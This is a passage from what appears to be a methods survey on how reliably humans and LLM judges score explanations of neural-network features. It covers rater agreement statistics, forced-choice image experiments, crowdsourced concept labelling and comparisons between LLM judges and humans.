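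A more detailed rubric leaves raters fewer choices. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early study of SAE features. It covered the annotator's confidence in the explanation, how consistently the activations fitted it, whether the feature's effect on the output fitted it, and how specific it was. Separate criteria make it easier to see why a feature scored badly, although "confidence" still depends on the person. A single annotator scored the features and neurons without knowing which were which. The features scored much higher, but the study can't show how much the scores would change with a different annotator.

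### Scales that people read differently

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. Some were chosen at random and others came from circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour. These circuits handle subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" and not "is" after "The parents", so "agreement" in the paper's results refers to this grammar task, not to agreement between the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers rated features significantly higher than neurons, and features from circuits higher than random ones.

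People can use a 101-point scale in many different ways. One worker may be more generous than another, or may use 50 to mean "no idea" where the other uses it to mean "half the examples fit". If each worker rates both features and neurons, these habits mostly cancel out when researchers compare the average scores for features and neurons, but they don't if one worker rates mainly features and the other mainly neurons.

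The workers also had to combine several kinds of evidence into one number. Their screen showed the tokens that activated the feature most, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers switched the feature off, and a series of example passages. These can suggest different meanings, as with the feature from Paulo and colleagues that activates on phrases about bidding but promotes words about war. One person might rate that feature highly because each half is clear, while another might rate it low because the halves don't fit together.

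### The Manifestation Unit study

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports agreement in much more detail, but its raters judged something different. The paper proposes Manifestation Units, which are structured records of what a network's components respond to and how those components are related. A chat system searches these records to answer questions. The human study covered two small vision networks, one that generates faces and one that classifies images. Its questions were grouped into short conversations, such as "What does dimension 63 encode?" followed by "Is it part of a family?"

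Evaluators rated the chat system's answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities: comprehensibility, faithfulness, correctness, usefulness, specificity, trustworthiness and coherence. These ratings measure the quality of the answers, not how interpretable a component is. A clear, well-organised answer could get a 5 for coherence even if the component responded to unrelated things. Some of the qualities are also hard to judge from the answer alone. Faithfulness means that the answer accurately reflects the network's behaviour, but an evaluator who can't inspect the network has to go by how convincing the answer sounds.

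Nine evaluators rated each system. The table gives agreement averaged over the seven qualities:

| | Face generator | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 315 | 297 |
| Exact agreement | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| Agreement within one point | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.022 | −0.009 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.021 | −0.009 |
| ICC of one evaluator's rating | 0.066 | 0.060 |
| ICC of the average of nine ratings | 0.377 | 0.353 |

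Krippendorff's alpha is another agreement measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. It can account for how far apart two ratings are, while Fleiss' kappa counts only exact matches.

Agreement within one point is easy to reach when most ratings are high. Suppose the evaluators ignored the answers and chose ratings at random, giving a 5 with probability 0.35, a 4 with 0.40, a 3 with 0.20 and a 2 with 0.05. The average would be 4.05, close to the real average of 4.01 for the face generator. Two evaluators would then give the same rating with probability

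0.35² + 0.40² + 0.20² + 0.05² = 0.325

and ratings within one point of each other with probability

0.325 + 2 × (0.35 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.785

These figures nearly match the observed 32.1% and 78.4%. The probabilities are invented, but the published kappa supports the same conclusion. A kappa of −0.022 with 32.1% exact agreement implies that chance alone would produce about 34% exact agreement. Evaluators who never read the answers could therefore have agreed within one point just as often.

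The ICC for the face generator means only 6.6% of the variation in ratings came from stable differences between answers. Averaging nine ratings cancels some of the noise and raises the ICC to 0.377, which is still poor. Reaching 0.75, the level that van der Ben and colleagues call good, would take about 43 equally inconsistent evaluators per answer.

### Did the evaluators differ only in strictness?

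The paper explains the low ICCs as a difference in calibration, which requires experts to be stricter than beginners but have the same order of preference. Experts were stricter, giving an average of 3.76 for the face generator, compared with 4.17 from beginners, and 3.75 for the classifier, compared with 4.40.

The evidence for a shared order is weak, as the low values of Kendall's W (0.260 for the face generator and 0.083 for the classifier) already suggested. With m evaluators, the average rank correlation between two of them is

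(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

For nine evaluators, this gives 0.17 and −0.03, so the evaluators of the classifier had essentially no shared order. These figures measure agreement on the order of the seven qualities, such as whether coherence scored higher than usefulness, while the ICC measures agreement about which answers were better.

The paper's averages don't match its claim that every group rated coherence and specificity highest, and usefulness and trustworthiness lowest. Beginners rating the classifier scored comprehensibility and correctness highest, with trustworthiness third and coherence fifth. Intermediate evaluators of the face generator also scored correctness and comprehensibility highest.

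The gap between beginners and experts is also too small to explain most of the disagreement. For the face generator, 32.1% of paired ratings were the same, 46.3% differed by one point and 21.6% differed by at least two. The average squared difference was therefore at least

0.463 × 1² + 0.216 × 2² = 1.33

Averaged over the seven qualities, the squared gap between beginners' and experts' averages is 0.20. Even if every pair of evaluators had matched a beginner with an expert, this gap would account for at most 15% of the squared difference. For the classifier, the same calculation gives 0.45 out of 1.40, or about 32%. The real shares must be lower, because nine evaluators in three groups can form at most 16 beginner-expert pairs out of 36.

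Evaluators with the same expertise can also differ in strictness. A consistency ICC would remove these differences too. The published figures are enough for a rough estimate, if all nine evaluators rated every answer and the alpha treats the ratings as ordinary numbers. Let S be the share of variance due to the answers, which is the ICC of one rating, and R the share due to evaluators' strictness. With nine evaluators and many answers,

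alpha ≈ (S − R/9) / (1 − R/9)

For the face generator, S is 0.066 and alpha is 0.021, so R is about 0.41. Removing that share gives a consistency ICC of 0.066 / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.11. For the classifier, R is about 0.62 and the consistency ICC is about 0.16.

The calibration account is therefore partly right. Differences in strictness seem to explain a large share of the variation, but much of that strictness comes from individual habits rather than expertise. After adjusting for strictness, the evaluators still agree very little about which answers are better. The paper's description of the expertise gap as "a feature, not a bug" doesn't help explain this remaining disagreement.

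Some of the disagreement may come from the answers themselves. The same system wrote all of them from the same kind of records, and the agreement figures imply that their underlying quality had a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points. Evaluators can hardly detect differences that small on a five-point scale. If the study had included some plainly wrong answers, the ICC would probably have been higher, even with the same evaluators rating in the same way. The low ICC is good evidence that these ratings can't be used to identify the better answers, but weak evidence that people in general can't judge explanations consistently.

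### What a replication would need

Anyone who wants to repeat a rating study needs the exact instructions and the screen that raters saw, since either can change how people understand the question. They also need to know who the raters were, because replacing beginners with experts could lower the average ratings even if the features stayed the same. They need the individual ratings, with several raters for each item, because averages don't show whether people agreed.

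| | MILAN | Gated SAE study | Manifestation Unit study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Full wording | Description of the task | Definitions of the seven qualities and ends of the scale |
| What raters saw | Screenshots of the form | Name of the open-source viewer | Example questions |
| Raters | Entry requirements, test and pay | Number of raters, described as experts | Number of evaluators and three levels of expertise |
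| Results | Dataset of labels | Counts of paired labels | Averages and agreement statistics |
| Raters per item | 3 | 1 | Apparently 9 |

The relation between the two ICCs in the Manifestation Unit study suggests that each item's score was an average over nine raters. The study had 15 raters in total, according to the main text, so at least three people rated both systems if both counts are right. Marks and colleagues published examples of their annotation screen, along with their code, data and SAEs, so another group could show new raters the same features.

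MILAN comes closest to meeting all these needs. Its annotators needed at least 100 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95%, and had to pass a test in which they chose the best description for two neurons. Another group could recruit similar people and give them the same form. Because the labels are public and each neuron has three, researchers could also test whether different labels lead to different predictions on new images without going back to the original annotators.

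Only one person rated each feature in the Gated SAE study, so measuring agreement would require new ratings, even for the original features. The published counts show how often a Gated feature got "yes" when its standard counterpart got "maybe", but not how often two experts disagree about the same feature. A second rating for even a quarter of the features would have given a first estimate of that rate.

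## Which study designs make human scores more repeatable?

Researchers can check raters' answers if they ask for predictions instead of opinions. They show a rater some evidence about a neuron or feature, ask which of two new inputs activates it more, and compare the answer with the recorded activations. Opinions can't be checked this way, so a study that collects them can't easily tell a careless rater from a careful one who sees the unit differently. A rater's strictness also matters much less in a prediction task, because she has to pick one input either way, and guessing gives a known score of 50%. SAEExplainer's two-text test uses this design, and intruder detection, in which the rater finds the one input that doesn't belong, is based on the same idea. The largest experiments of this kind are on vision models and use example images instead of a written explanation.

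### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) studied units of GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. Participants saw two sets of nine images on opposite sides of the screen, one set that strongly activated a unit and one with the lowest activations. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appeared between the sets. Participants tried to choose the photograph that also activated the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer.

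Ten participants did this for 45 units. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the reference images were photographs, and 82% when they were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit. With no reference images, they were close to 50%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines an explanation's utility as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it. By that definition, the photographs would have a utility of about 42 percentage points.

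In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 units, participants using the same display were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. The photograph result was almost identical to the first experiment's, but the synthetic-image result was ten points lower. The reported margin was 4 points in both experiments, so differences between participants can't easily explain the drop. But that margin doesn't account for the choice of units, which also changed. Showing only one reference image reduced accuracy to 73% with photographs and 64% with synthetic images.

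Before the main task, participants also rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs for three units, on a scale from −100 to 100. Their ratings varied greatly and averaged near neutral. People who disagreed about whether the synthetic images made sense could still use them to predict the network's responses, though they may not have been able to say what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised when a participant picked the right image.

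Experts and lay people did about equally well, while experts in the Manifestation Unit study rated more strictly than beginners. But with only 10 experts and 13 lay people, the experiment could have missed a small difference. Borowski and colleagues also repeated six trials per condition at the end of the first experiment. Participants usually gave the same answer again when they had reference images, but many remembered the trials, so the result probably overstates their consistency.

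### How many answers does a unit need?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, moved the task to Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested 767 units from nine models. Each worker did at least five practice trials, 40 real ones and five catch trials with an obvious answer. The researchers accepted only workers with at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. They then excluded anyone who missed more than one catch trial, finished in under 135 or over 2,500 seconds, or chose the same screen position in over 90% of trials.

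Of 133,310 responses, 76,000 passed every check. Another 10,570 failed only because the worker had taken part before. The remaining 46,740 (35%) failed for other reasons. If those had all been guesses, including every response would have lowered a score of 0.80 to about 0.70. A replication therefore needs the same exclusion rules as well as the same images. A study that asks for opinions could also check timing and screen position, but catch trials need questions with a right answer.

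Each unit got 30 responses, three for each of ten sets of images, and its score is the share that were correct. If the true share is 0.80, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 0.07, so two runs of the study could easily differ by 0.10 on the same unit. A model's average score is much more stable. Units' scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 in a pilot, so the average over 84 units has a standard error of about 0.016. With photographs as references, all nine models averaged about 0.80, and few of the differences between them were significant.

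The group's follow-up allows an estimate of the reliability of single units' scores. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, simulated the noise in 30 responses and put the highest correlation that any predictor could reach with the human scores at 0.82. If this is the correlation between measured and true scores, the reliability is its square, 0.67, which counts as moderate on the scale that van der Ben and colleagues use. For one response instead of 30, it would be

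0.67 / (0.67 + 30 × 0.33) ≈ 0.06

A single rating in the Manifestation Unit study had an ICC of about 0.066. The close match with the forced-choice result is a coincidence, since the two studies measured different things, but it suggests that one forced choice is no more reliable than one opinion. Forced choice helps because the answers are quick and cheap to collect (Zimmermann and colleagues paid about 7 cents per real trial) and averaging them removes random mistakes. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 44 responses per unit.

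### Less extreme images

Both studies made the task as easy as possible by taking the two test images from the extremes of the unit's activations. For two of the nine models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with test images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, while keeping the reference images at the extremes. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, where participants shown synthetic references did hardly better than chance.

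The drop also varied between units, and high scores on the easy task were a poor guide to which units would stay predictable. The easy version may therefore give a fairly reliable ranking of units that doesn't hold for the rest of their activations. Zimmermann and colleagues checked 15 units and found that activations tapered off smoothly from a single peak. This suggests the drop didn't arise because the weaker images belonged to a separate behaviour that the references never showed.

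### Replacing the raters with image similarity

A participant can solve the task by picking the photograph that looks more like the strongly activating images. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested a program that does the same. It chose whichever test image was closest to any of the nine references according to LPIPS, which compares two images by the activations they produce in an image classifier. The program predicted people's choices with an AUC of up to 0.71 in two early layers of ResNet-50, another image classifier. It did worse in later layers, perhaps because units there respond more to kinds of object than to colours and textures. The researchers restricted the rest of their analysis of artificial networks to an early layer.

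The follow-up by Zimmermann and colleagues uses DreamSim, a similarity measure trained on human judgments of which images look alike. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test image q and a set of references E, with + for strong activation and − for weak. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

p = σ(α × [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

The function σ converts any number to a probability, and α sets the program's confidence. The unit's machine score is the average of p over 20 trials. As with embedding scores, the same images should always give the same score.

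Someone who coded this from the paper would nonetheless get different scores. The paper gives α as 0.16 and describes the similarities as cosines, which are at most 1. The bracketed term is then at most 4, and p is at most σ(0.64), or about 0.65. But the reported average for the easiest units is 0.99. Dividing by 0.16 would allow scores that high, so the printed formula probably multiplies by α where it should divide.

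Across the units from the 2023 experiment, machine and human scores correlated at 0.80, close to the estimated maximum of 0.82. The models' average scores correlated at 0.98, but the 14 points in that comparison include several versions of the task for two models. If these are the harder versions, they spread out the averages and make a high correlation easier to get.

Zimmermann and colleagues ran a stronger test on units that nobody had rated. They used the machine score to pick the 42 units predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two models, then recruited 236 participants. People did best on the easy units and worst on the hard ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation of 0.85 is inflated because the new units came only from the two extremes, but the machine score correctly predicted in advance which units people would find easy or hard.

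The machine score has the same limitation as the easy task, because both are based on extreme images. It also may not work for other kinds of explanation. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) compared several automated measures with psychophysical experiments and found that the measures didn't reflect what people found interpretable. Neither program reads written explanations, so neither could distinguish between "dog" and "pet" as labels for the same unit.

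### Measuring a correlation with crowdworkers

Oikarinen and colleagues designed their crowdsourcing study to score written explanations on the full range of a neuron's activations, not just on their recall for its top images. They aimed to measure the correlation between the neuron's activations and the presence of the explained concept across all 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

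The raters saw 15 images at a time and selected all that contained a given concept, such as a ground beetle. They could look up unfamiliar terms. They never saw the activations, so they couldn't favour an explanation, and the question has a right answer for most images. But each screen of 15 images cost $0.06, so having three raters label every image for a single explanation would cost about $600.

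Labelling a random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no beetles. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to guess which images contain the concept. They drew image i with a probability proportional to

|āᵢ × c̄ᵢ + 0.001|

Here ā is the neuron's activation and c̄ is SigLIP's prediction, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 images contain a beetle and SigLIP labels every image correctly. Then c̄ is about 31.6 for a beetle image and about −0.03 for any other image. A beetle image with an activation three standard deviations above average is then about 13,000 times as likely to enter the sample as a beetle-free image with an activation 0.2 standard deviations below average.

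The weights described earlier then correct the final score for this uneven sampling. In tests with simulated and real raters, this importance sampling needed about 30 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. A simpler version that used only the activations did less well but still clearly beat random sampling.

The method can work even if SigLIP makes some mistakes, as long as its output is useful. If SigLIP fails to detect a beetle in an image and the neuron hardly responds to it, the image is very unlikely to enter the sample, but has a very large weight if it does. These cases balance out over many samples, but in a single sample of 90 images, one of them can badly distort the score.

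### Why a few mistakes swamp a rare concept

Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. This sounds tolerable, but consider what happens if one rater labels all 50,000 images for a concept present in 50:

false positives: 49,950 × 0.13 ≈ 6,500

true positives: 50 × 0.87 ≈ 44

Fewer than 1% of the images marked as containing the concept really contain it. Even if the neuron activated on exactly the 50 images that contain the concept, its correlation with these labels would be only about 0.07. Taking the majority vote of three raters lowers the error rate to 4.6%, which still gives about 2,300 false positives and only 48 true positives.

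A better way to pool the votes takes the concept's rarity into account. With an error rate η, a prior probability β that the concept is present, and y "yes" votes out of m, Bayes' rule gives

P(present) = β(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) / [β(1 − η)^y η^(m−y) + (1 − β)η^y (1 − η)^(m−y)]

Each "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.87 / 0.13, or about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same number. If the prior is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. One "yes" raises the probability to about 6%, two to 31% and three to 75%. The table compares this with simpler ways of pooling three votes:

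| Votes | Average | Majority | Bayes, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 yes | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.67 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 1 yes, 2 no | 0.33 | 0 | 0.002 |

Majority voting and Bayes' rule differ most on a split vote. If two raters see a beetle and one doesn't, the majority result is a clear "yes". Under Bayes' rule, the "no" cancels one "yes", so the result is the same as for a single "yes".

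Oikarinen and colleagues tried a prior of 1% for every image and a prior set to SigLIP's estimate for each image. Pooling with SigLIP's estimates needed about a fifth as many ratings as the other rules to reach the same accuracy. The 1% prior did about as well as majority voting. This is unsurprising with two raters, because both rules give a high value only if both raters say "yes", and correlation does not depend on whether that value is 0.31 or 1.

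The final study used 90 images and two raters per explanation, at a cost of $0.72 per explanation, or $720 for 1,000. The comparison figure of $108,000 is an estimate, calculated by multiplying $720 by the 30-fold saving from sampling and the fivefold saving from pooling. The fivefold saving depends on SigLIP's estimates, so by the same arithmetic a purely human score of the same accuracy would cost about $3,600. At the study's actual budget, the expected error in each correlation was about 12% with SigLIP's estimates and 16% with the 1% prior.

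### Can the pooled ratings be trusted?

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but some images confuse everyone. Suppose the concept is "lizard", and 3% of the images without lizards show salamanders and similar animals that every rater accepts. If raters make independent errors on 10.3% of the other images without lizards, the overall error rate is still 13%. But an image with three "yes" votes now has only about an 18% chance of showing a lizard, instead of 75%. A second group of raters would probably repeat the mistake. Nine people rated each image in the test that produced the error rate, so researchers could use those ratings to check whether unanimous mistakes are more common than they would be if errors were independent.

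The 13% error rate comes from 300 images and five neurons that Oikarinen and colleagues chose because their concepts were clear, such as "lizard". People probably disagree more about vaguer concepts such as "long, thin objects". But if the test images included many near misses, 6,500 false positives is too high an estimate for the whole of ImageNet, because raters are unlikely to mistake a random photograph of a car for a lizard 13% of the time. Using a single rate also assumes that raters are as likely to miss a lizard as to see one that isn't there.

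A more serious problem is that SigLIP can outweigh the raters in what looks like a human score. Its estimates range from 0.1% to 99.9%. If SigLIP gives 0.1% and both raters say "yes", the pooled probability is about 4%. If it gives 99.9% and both say "no", the result is about 96%. At either extreme, it takes four unanimous raters to overrule SigLIP, and the study had two. Scores pooled this way may well be more accurate, but they can't serve as independent evidence that a model like SigLIP agrees with people. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version a hybrid and also report results with the 1% prior.

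### Five explanation methods compared

The study compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Three of them are CLIP-Dissect, MAIA and Linear Explanations, which had to use a single concept per neuron and chose it with SigLIP. The fourth, INVERT, picks the class label with the highest AUC, and the fifth, Describe-and-Dissect, has language models describe the neuron's top images. The table gives average correlations:

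| Method | ResNet-50, 1% prior | ResNet-50, SigLIP prior | ViT-B-16, 1% prior | ViT-B-16, SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, possibly because it was the only one of the five methods designed to explain the whole range of activations. With the 1% prior, however, its lead over the next method is only about 1.2 standard errors on each network. Comparing the methods neuron by neuron might give a clearer result, since some neurons are harder to explain with any method. SigLIP's estimates raised the score of Linear Explanations on ViT-B-16 by 0.087, the largest increase in the table. A score that includes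 these estimates could unfairly favor a method that chooses concepts with SigLIP.

The lower places in the ranking are less stable. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect is second with the 1% prior and third with SigLIP's, while on ViT-B-16 it is last with both. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the five methods using an automated score, also based on SigLIP, and conclude that its ranking agreed with the human one. The two rankings match on ViT-B-16, but on ResNet-50 Describe-and-Dissect is fourth by the automated score and second when people rate it without SigLIP's estimates.

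The results for the two methods based on language models also depend on which models were used. To save money, Oikarinen and colleagues ran Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5, and MAIA with a newer version of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4V. MAIA produced no description on its first run for about 10 ResNet-50 neurons and 20 ViT-B-16 neurons, so they ran it again on those.

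## How closely do LLM judges agree with human judges?

Researchers check an LLM judge by having people score a small sample of features. If the judge gives similar results, the researchers use it to score the rest. This check is much weaker evidence if the people and the judge did different tasks.

### The first comparisons

OpenAI found in 2023 that people preferred explanations with higher simulation scores. This supports the order of the scores but not their size, because a person can prefer an explanation that scored 0.6 to one that scored 0.1 and still think both are poor. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a study of SAEs for vision models, goes further than this when it cites the result as evidence that LLM explanations align well with human judgments.

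In 2024, Paulo and colleagues had people rate explanations on a four-point scale, but had LLM judges classify passages through detection and fuzzing. A rating of 3 and an accuracy of 80% measure different things, so a disagreement between the human and LLM scores could come from the judge or from the difference in tasks.

### Finding the intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave people and LLMs the same task. The judge reads five passages of 32 tokens each and picks the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. As in fuzzing, the activating passages have their active tokens marked, and the intruder has about as many marks on random tokens. For the "stop" feature, four passages might have "stop" marked and the fifth might have "music" marked.

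Intruder detection uses no written explanation, so a poor explainer can't lower the score. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can tell intuitively which passages activate it, even if the pattern is hard to put into words. In each question, the four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, and the researchers vary which tenth they use. The feature's score is the share of intruders the judge finds, and random guessing would average 20%.

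The features came from SAEs trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Paulo and Belrose were the human judges, and usually answered 10 to 20 questions for each of 56 features. They shuffled the features to avoid long runs of questions about the same one, because a person remembers the previous question while an LLM starts each one afresh.

Human judges averaged 65%, and 78% on the passages with the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 questions per feature, and its scores ranked the features in much the same order as the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

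People mostly scored higher than Claude. Paulo and Belrose find this reassuring because it suggests that LLMs aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. The difference also means that Claude's scores understate how interpretable the features are to people. A rank correlation doesn't show this.

### Why both judges need the same task

Paulo and Belrose also scored the 56 features by fuzzing, detection and a new method called example embedding. In example embedding, a small model tests whether a new activating passage resembles other activating passages more than it resembles non-activating ones. The table gives the correlations with intruder scores:

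| Method | With human intruder scores | With LLM intruder scores |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by an LLM | 0.84 | |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Human intruder scores correlate at 0.50 with LLM detection scores. Most of the shortfall comes from the difference in task, because detection scores correlate at only 0.59 with intruder scores even when an LLM produces both. Unlike a detection judge, an intruder judge sees marked tokens and needs no explanation. The correlation of 0.50 is therefore weak evidence that LLMs are poor substitutes for human judges.

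Giving human and LLM judges the same task also puts their scores on the same scale, so Paulo and Belrose could see that people scored higher. They couldn't have learned this by comparing four-point ratings with accuracies.

### How much disagreement comes from sampling noise?

Each score rests on a limited number of questions, so even two judges who found every feature equally hard would get somewhat different scores. Suppose the features' true scores average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.25, which roughly fits the reported spread. The variance of single answers within a feature is then 0.65 × 0.35 − 0.25², or about 0.165, and the reliability of a score based on n questions is

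0.25² / (0.25² + 0.165 / n)

This gives a reliability of 0.85 for a person with 15 questions and 0.95 for Claude with 50. The highest correlation we would expect between their scores is therefore √(0.85 × 0.95), or about 0.90. The observed correlation of 0.85 is close to that, so random error could explain most of their disagreement about which features are interpretable.

Two people also judged 40 features, with three to five questions per feature, and their scores correlated at 0.87. If they had answered different questions, the formula would give a maximum correlation of about 0.60 with four questions per feature. They therefore probably answered the same questions, so an unusually easy or hard one would have raised or lowered both their scores. Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69, so Claude agreed with one of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

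Scores from the four larger LLMs that Paulo and Belrose tested correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another, but at 0.77 to 0.84 with the human scores. Noise can explain most of this gap. Each LLM answered 100 questions per feature in this comparison and people answered fewer, so the human scores were noisier. Dividing each correlation by the maximum that the noise allows gives 0.87 to 0.93 between LLMs and 0.85 to 0.92 between LLMs and people. The original gap is therefore only weak evidence that LLMs share mistakes that people don't make.

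### Matching answers without matching scores

Several papers from 2026 check their LLM judge against humans. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train SAEs that discourages splitting one concept between several features. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, does a version of detection. For the human check, three annotators each read 15 activating passages for each of 30 features, wrote their own explanations, and predicted which of 15 new passages would activate the feature, giving 450 answers per annotator.

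| | Answers matching GPT-5-mini's | Answers that differed | Correlation of feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 97.8% | 10 | 0.74 |
| Annotator 2 | 96.7% | 15 | 0.63 |
| Annotator 3 | 97.6% | 11 | 0.86 |

Jin and colleagues report averages of 97.3% and 0.74, and conclude that GPT-5-mini is a suitable substitute for people. Both averages come from the same answers but give quite different impressions.

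One reason is that tests like this usually include many passages that have nothing to do with the feature. Suppose 11 of the 15 passages are so clearly unrelated that every judge rejects them. Then 330 of the 450 answers match automatically. If 12 answers differ, they are all among the other 120, so the judges agree on only 90% of those.

The scores may also be too similar for a correlation to be high. In this invented example, two judges each answer 15 questions about five features, and the table shows how many they get right:

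| Feature | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Judge 2 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 15 | 14 |

If both judges made the same mistake on feature E, they gave different answers to only two of the 75 questions and agreed on 97.3%. Yet their scores correlate at only 0.17, because each judge's scores differ by at most one point between features. If both had instead made the same three mistakes on E and scored 12 on it, they would still have agreed on 97.3% of the questions, but the correlation would have been 0.85.

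The real scores were probably bunched in a similar way. In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini's scores averaged about 0.92, or roughly 14 correct answers out of 15, for the two kinds of SAE that supplied the 30 features. The high match supports using GPT-5-mini for averages, but the correlation of 0.74 matters more for picking out individual features.

The annotators wrote their own explanations, so an annotator's score could differ from GPT-5-mini's because she judged differently or because she had a different explanation. Jin and colleagues don't report how well the annotators agreed with one another, so we can't tell whether 0.74 is lower than the agreement between two people.

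### When the authors are the raters

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) presents an agent that explains what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model produce, and how the two are connected. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores the explanation of the connection from 1 to 5, and 4 or higher is a pass.

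Two of the authors rated 40 features without seeing DeepSeek's scores or each other's:

| | The two authors | DeepSeek and author 1 | DeepSeek and author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Same pass-or-fail verdict | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

DeepSeek agreed with the authors nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa between the authors was 0.83 for the pass-or-fail verdicts. In a second task, they labelled each connection as an equivalence, a shift in meaning or a break, and agreed on 70% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.58. The paper's claim that 70.7% of features have inputs and outputs with different meanings depends on labels of this second kind. An LLM helped to assign them, but the authors didn't compare its labels with their own in the human study.

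A second LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with DeepSeek less closely than the authors did. It rescored explanations from the full set of 250 features, and its pass-or-fail verdict matched DeepSeek's in 80.4% of cases, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The samples may explain part of the difference, because Liu and colleagues chose the 40 features to cover low, middle and high scores, which tends to raise a correlation and may have left fewer borderline cases.

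But the authors also knew what their scale was meant to measure. Outside raters with only the written instructions might have agreed less with DeepSeek. Paulo and Belrose's human scores have a similar limitation, although an author's interpretation of a scale can't make an intruder easier to find.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to rate from 1 to 5 how consistently a feature's top passages fit a pattern. Human annotators rated 100 features using the same instructions. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's for 91 features, differed by one point for seven and differed by two points for two.

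This agreement is far closer than in the Manifestation Unit study, where evaluators gave identical ratings only 32% of the time. The instructions probably help, because they define a 5 as a clear pattern with no exceptions and a 4 as a clear pattern with one or two exceptions. Agreement is also easier when most ratings are high, and GPT-4o's average for ScopeSAE's features was 4.44. If 60% of ratings were 5, 27% were 4, 10% were 3 and 3% were 2, chance would give 44% identical ratings, but kappa would still be about 0.84. Zeng and colleagues don't say how many people did the rating or whether they had seen GPT-4o's answers. Seeing those answers could also explain the close agreement.

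The annotators and GPT-4o also sorted the features into four types, but the paper compares only the totals:

| Type of feature | Human annotators | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One word or its variants | 31% | 33% |
| A concept expressed in different words | 42% | 38% |
| A pattern in the context | 8% | 6% |
| Punctuation, fragments or noise | 19% | 23% |

Zeng and colleagues take the similar totals as evidence that GPT-4o reproduces the human categories. But these totals could occur with anywhere from 0 to 94 matching labels, so they provide almost no evidence about whether GPT-4o classified individual features as the humans did.

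### Agreement on the same mistakes

Two judges who both answer a yes-or-no question incorrectly still agree. On Jin and colleagues' 30 features, GPT-5-mini differed from the annotators on only about 2.7% of answers. If it was as accurate on these features as in their main experiment, it got about 8% of the answers wrong. In that case, GPT-5-mini and the annotator were both wrong on at least 5% of answers, about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's mistakes.

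Human and LLM judges make some of the same mistakes because a feature doesn't activate on text similar to the text that activates it, and these mistakes should lower the score. They make others because the example passages are unrepresentative, which can lead a person and an LLM to the same narrow explanation and the same wrong predictions.

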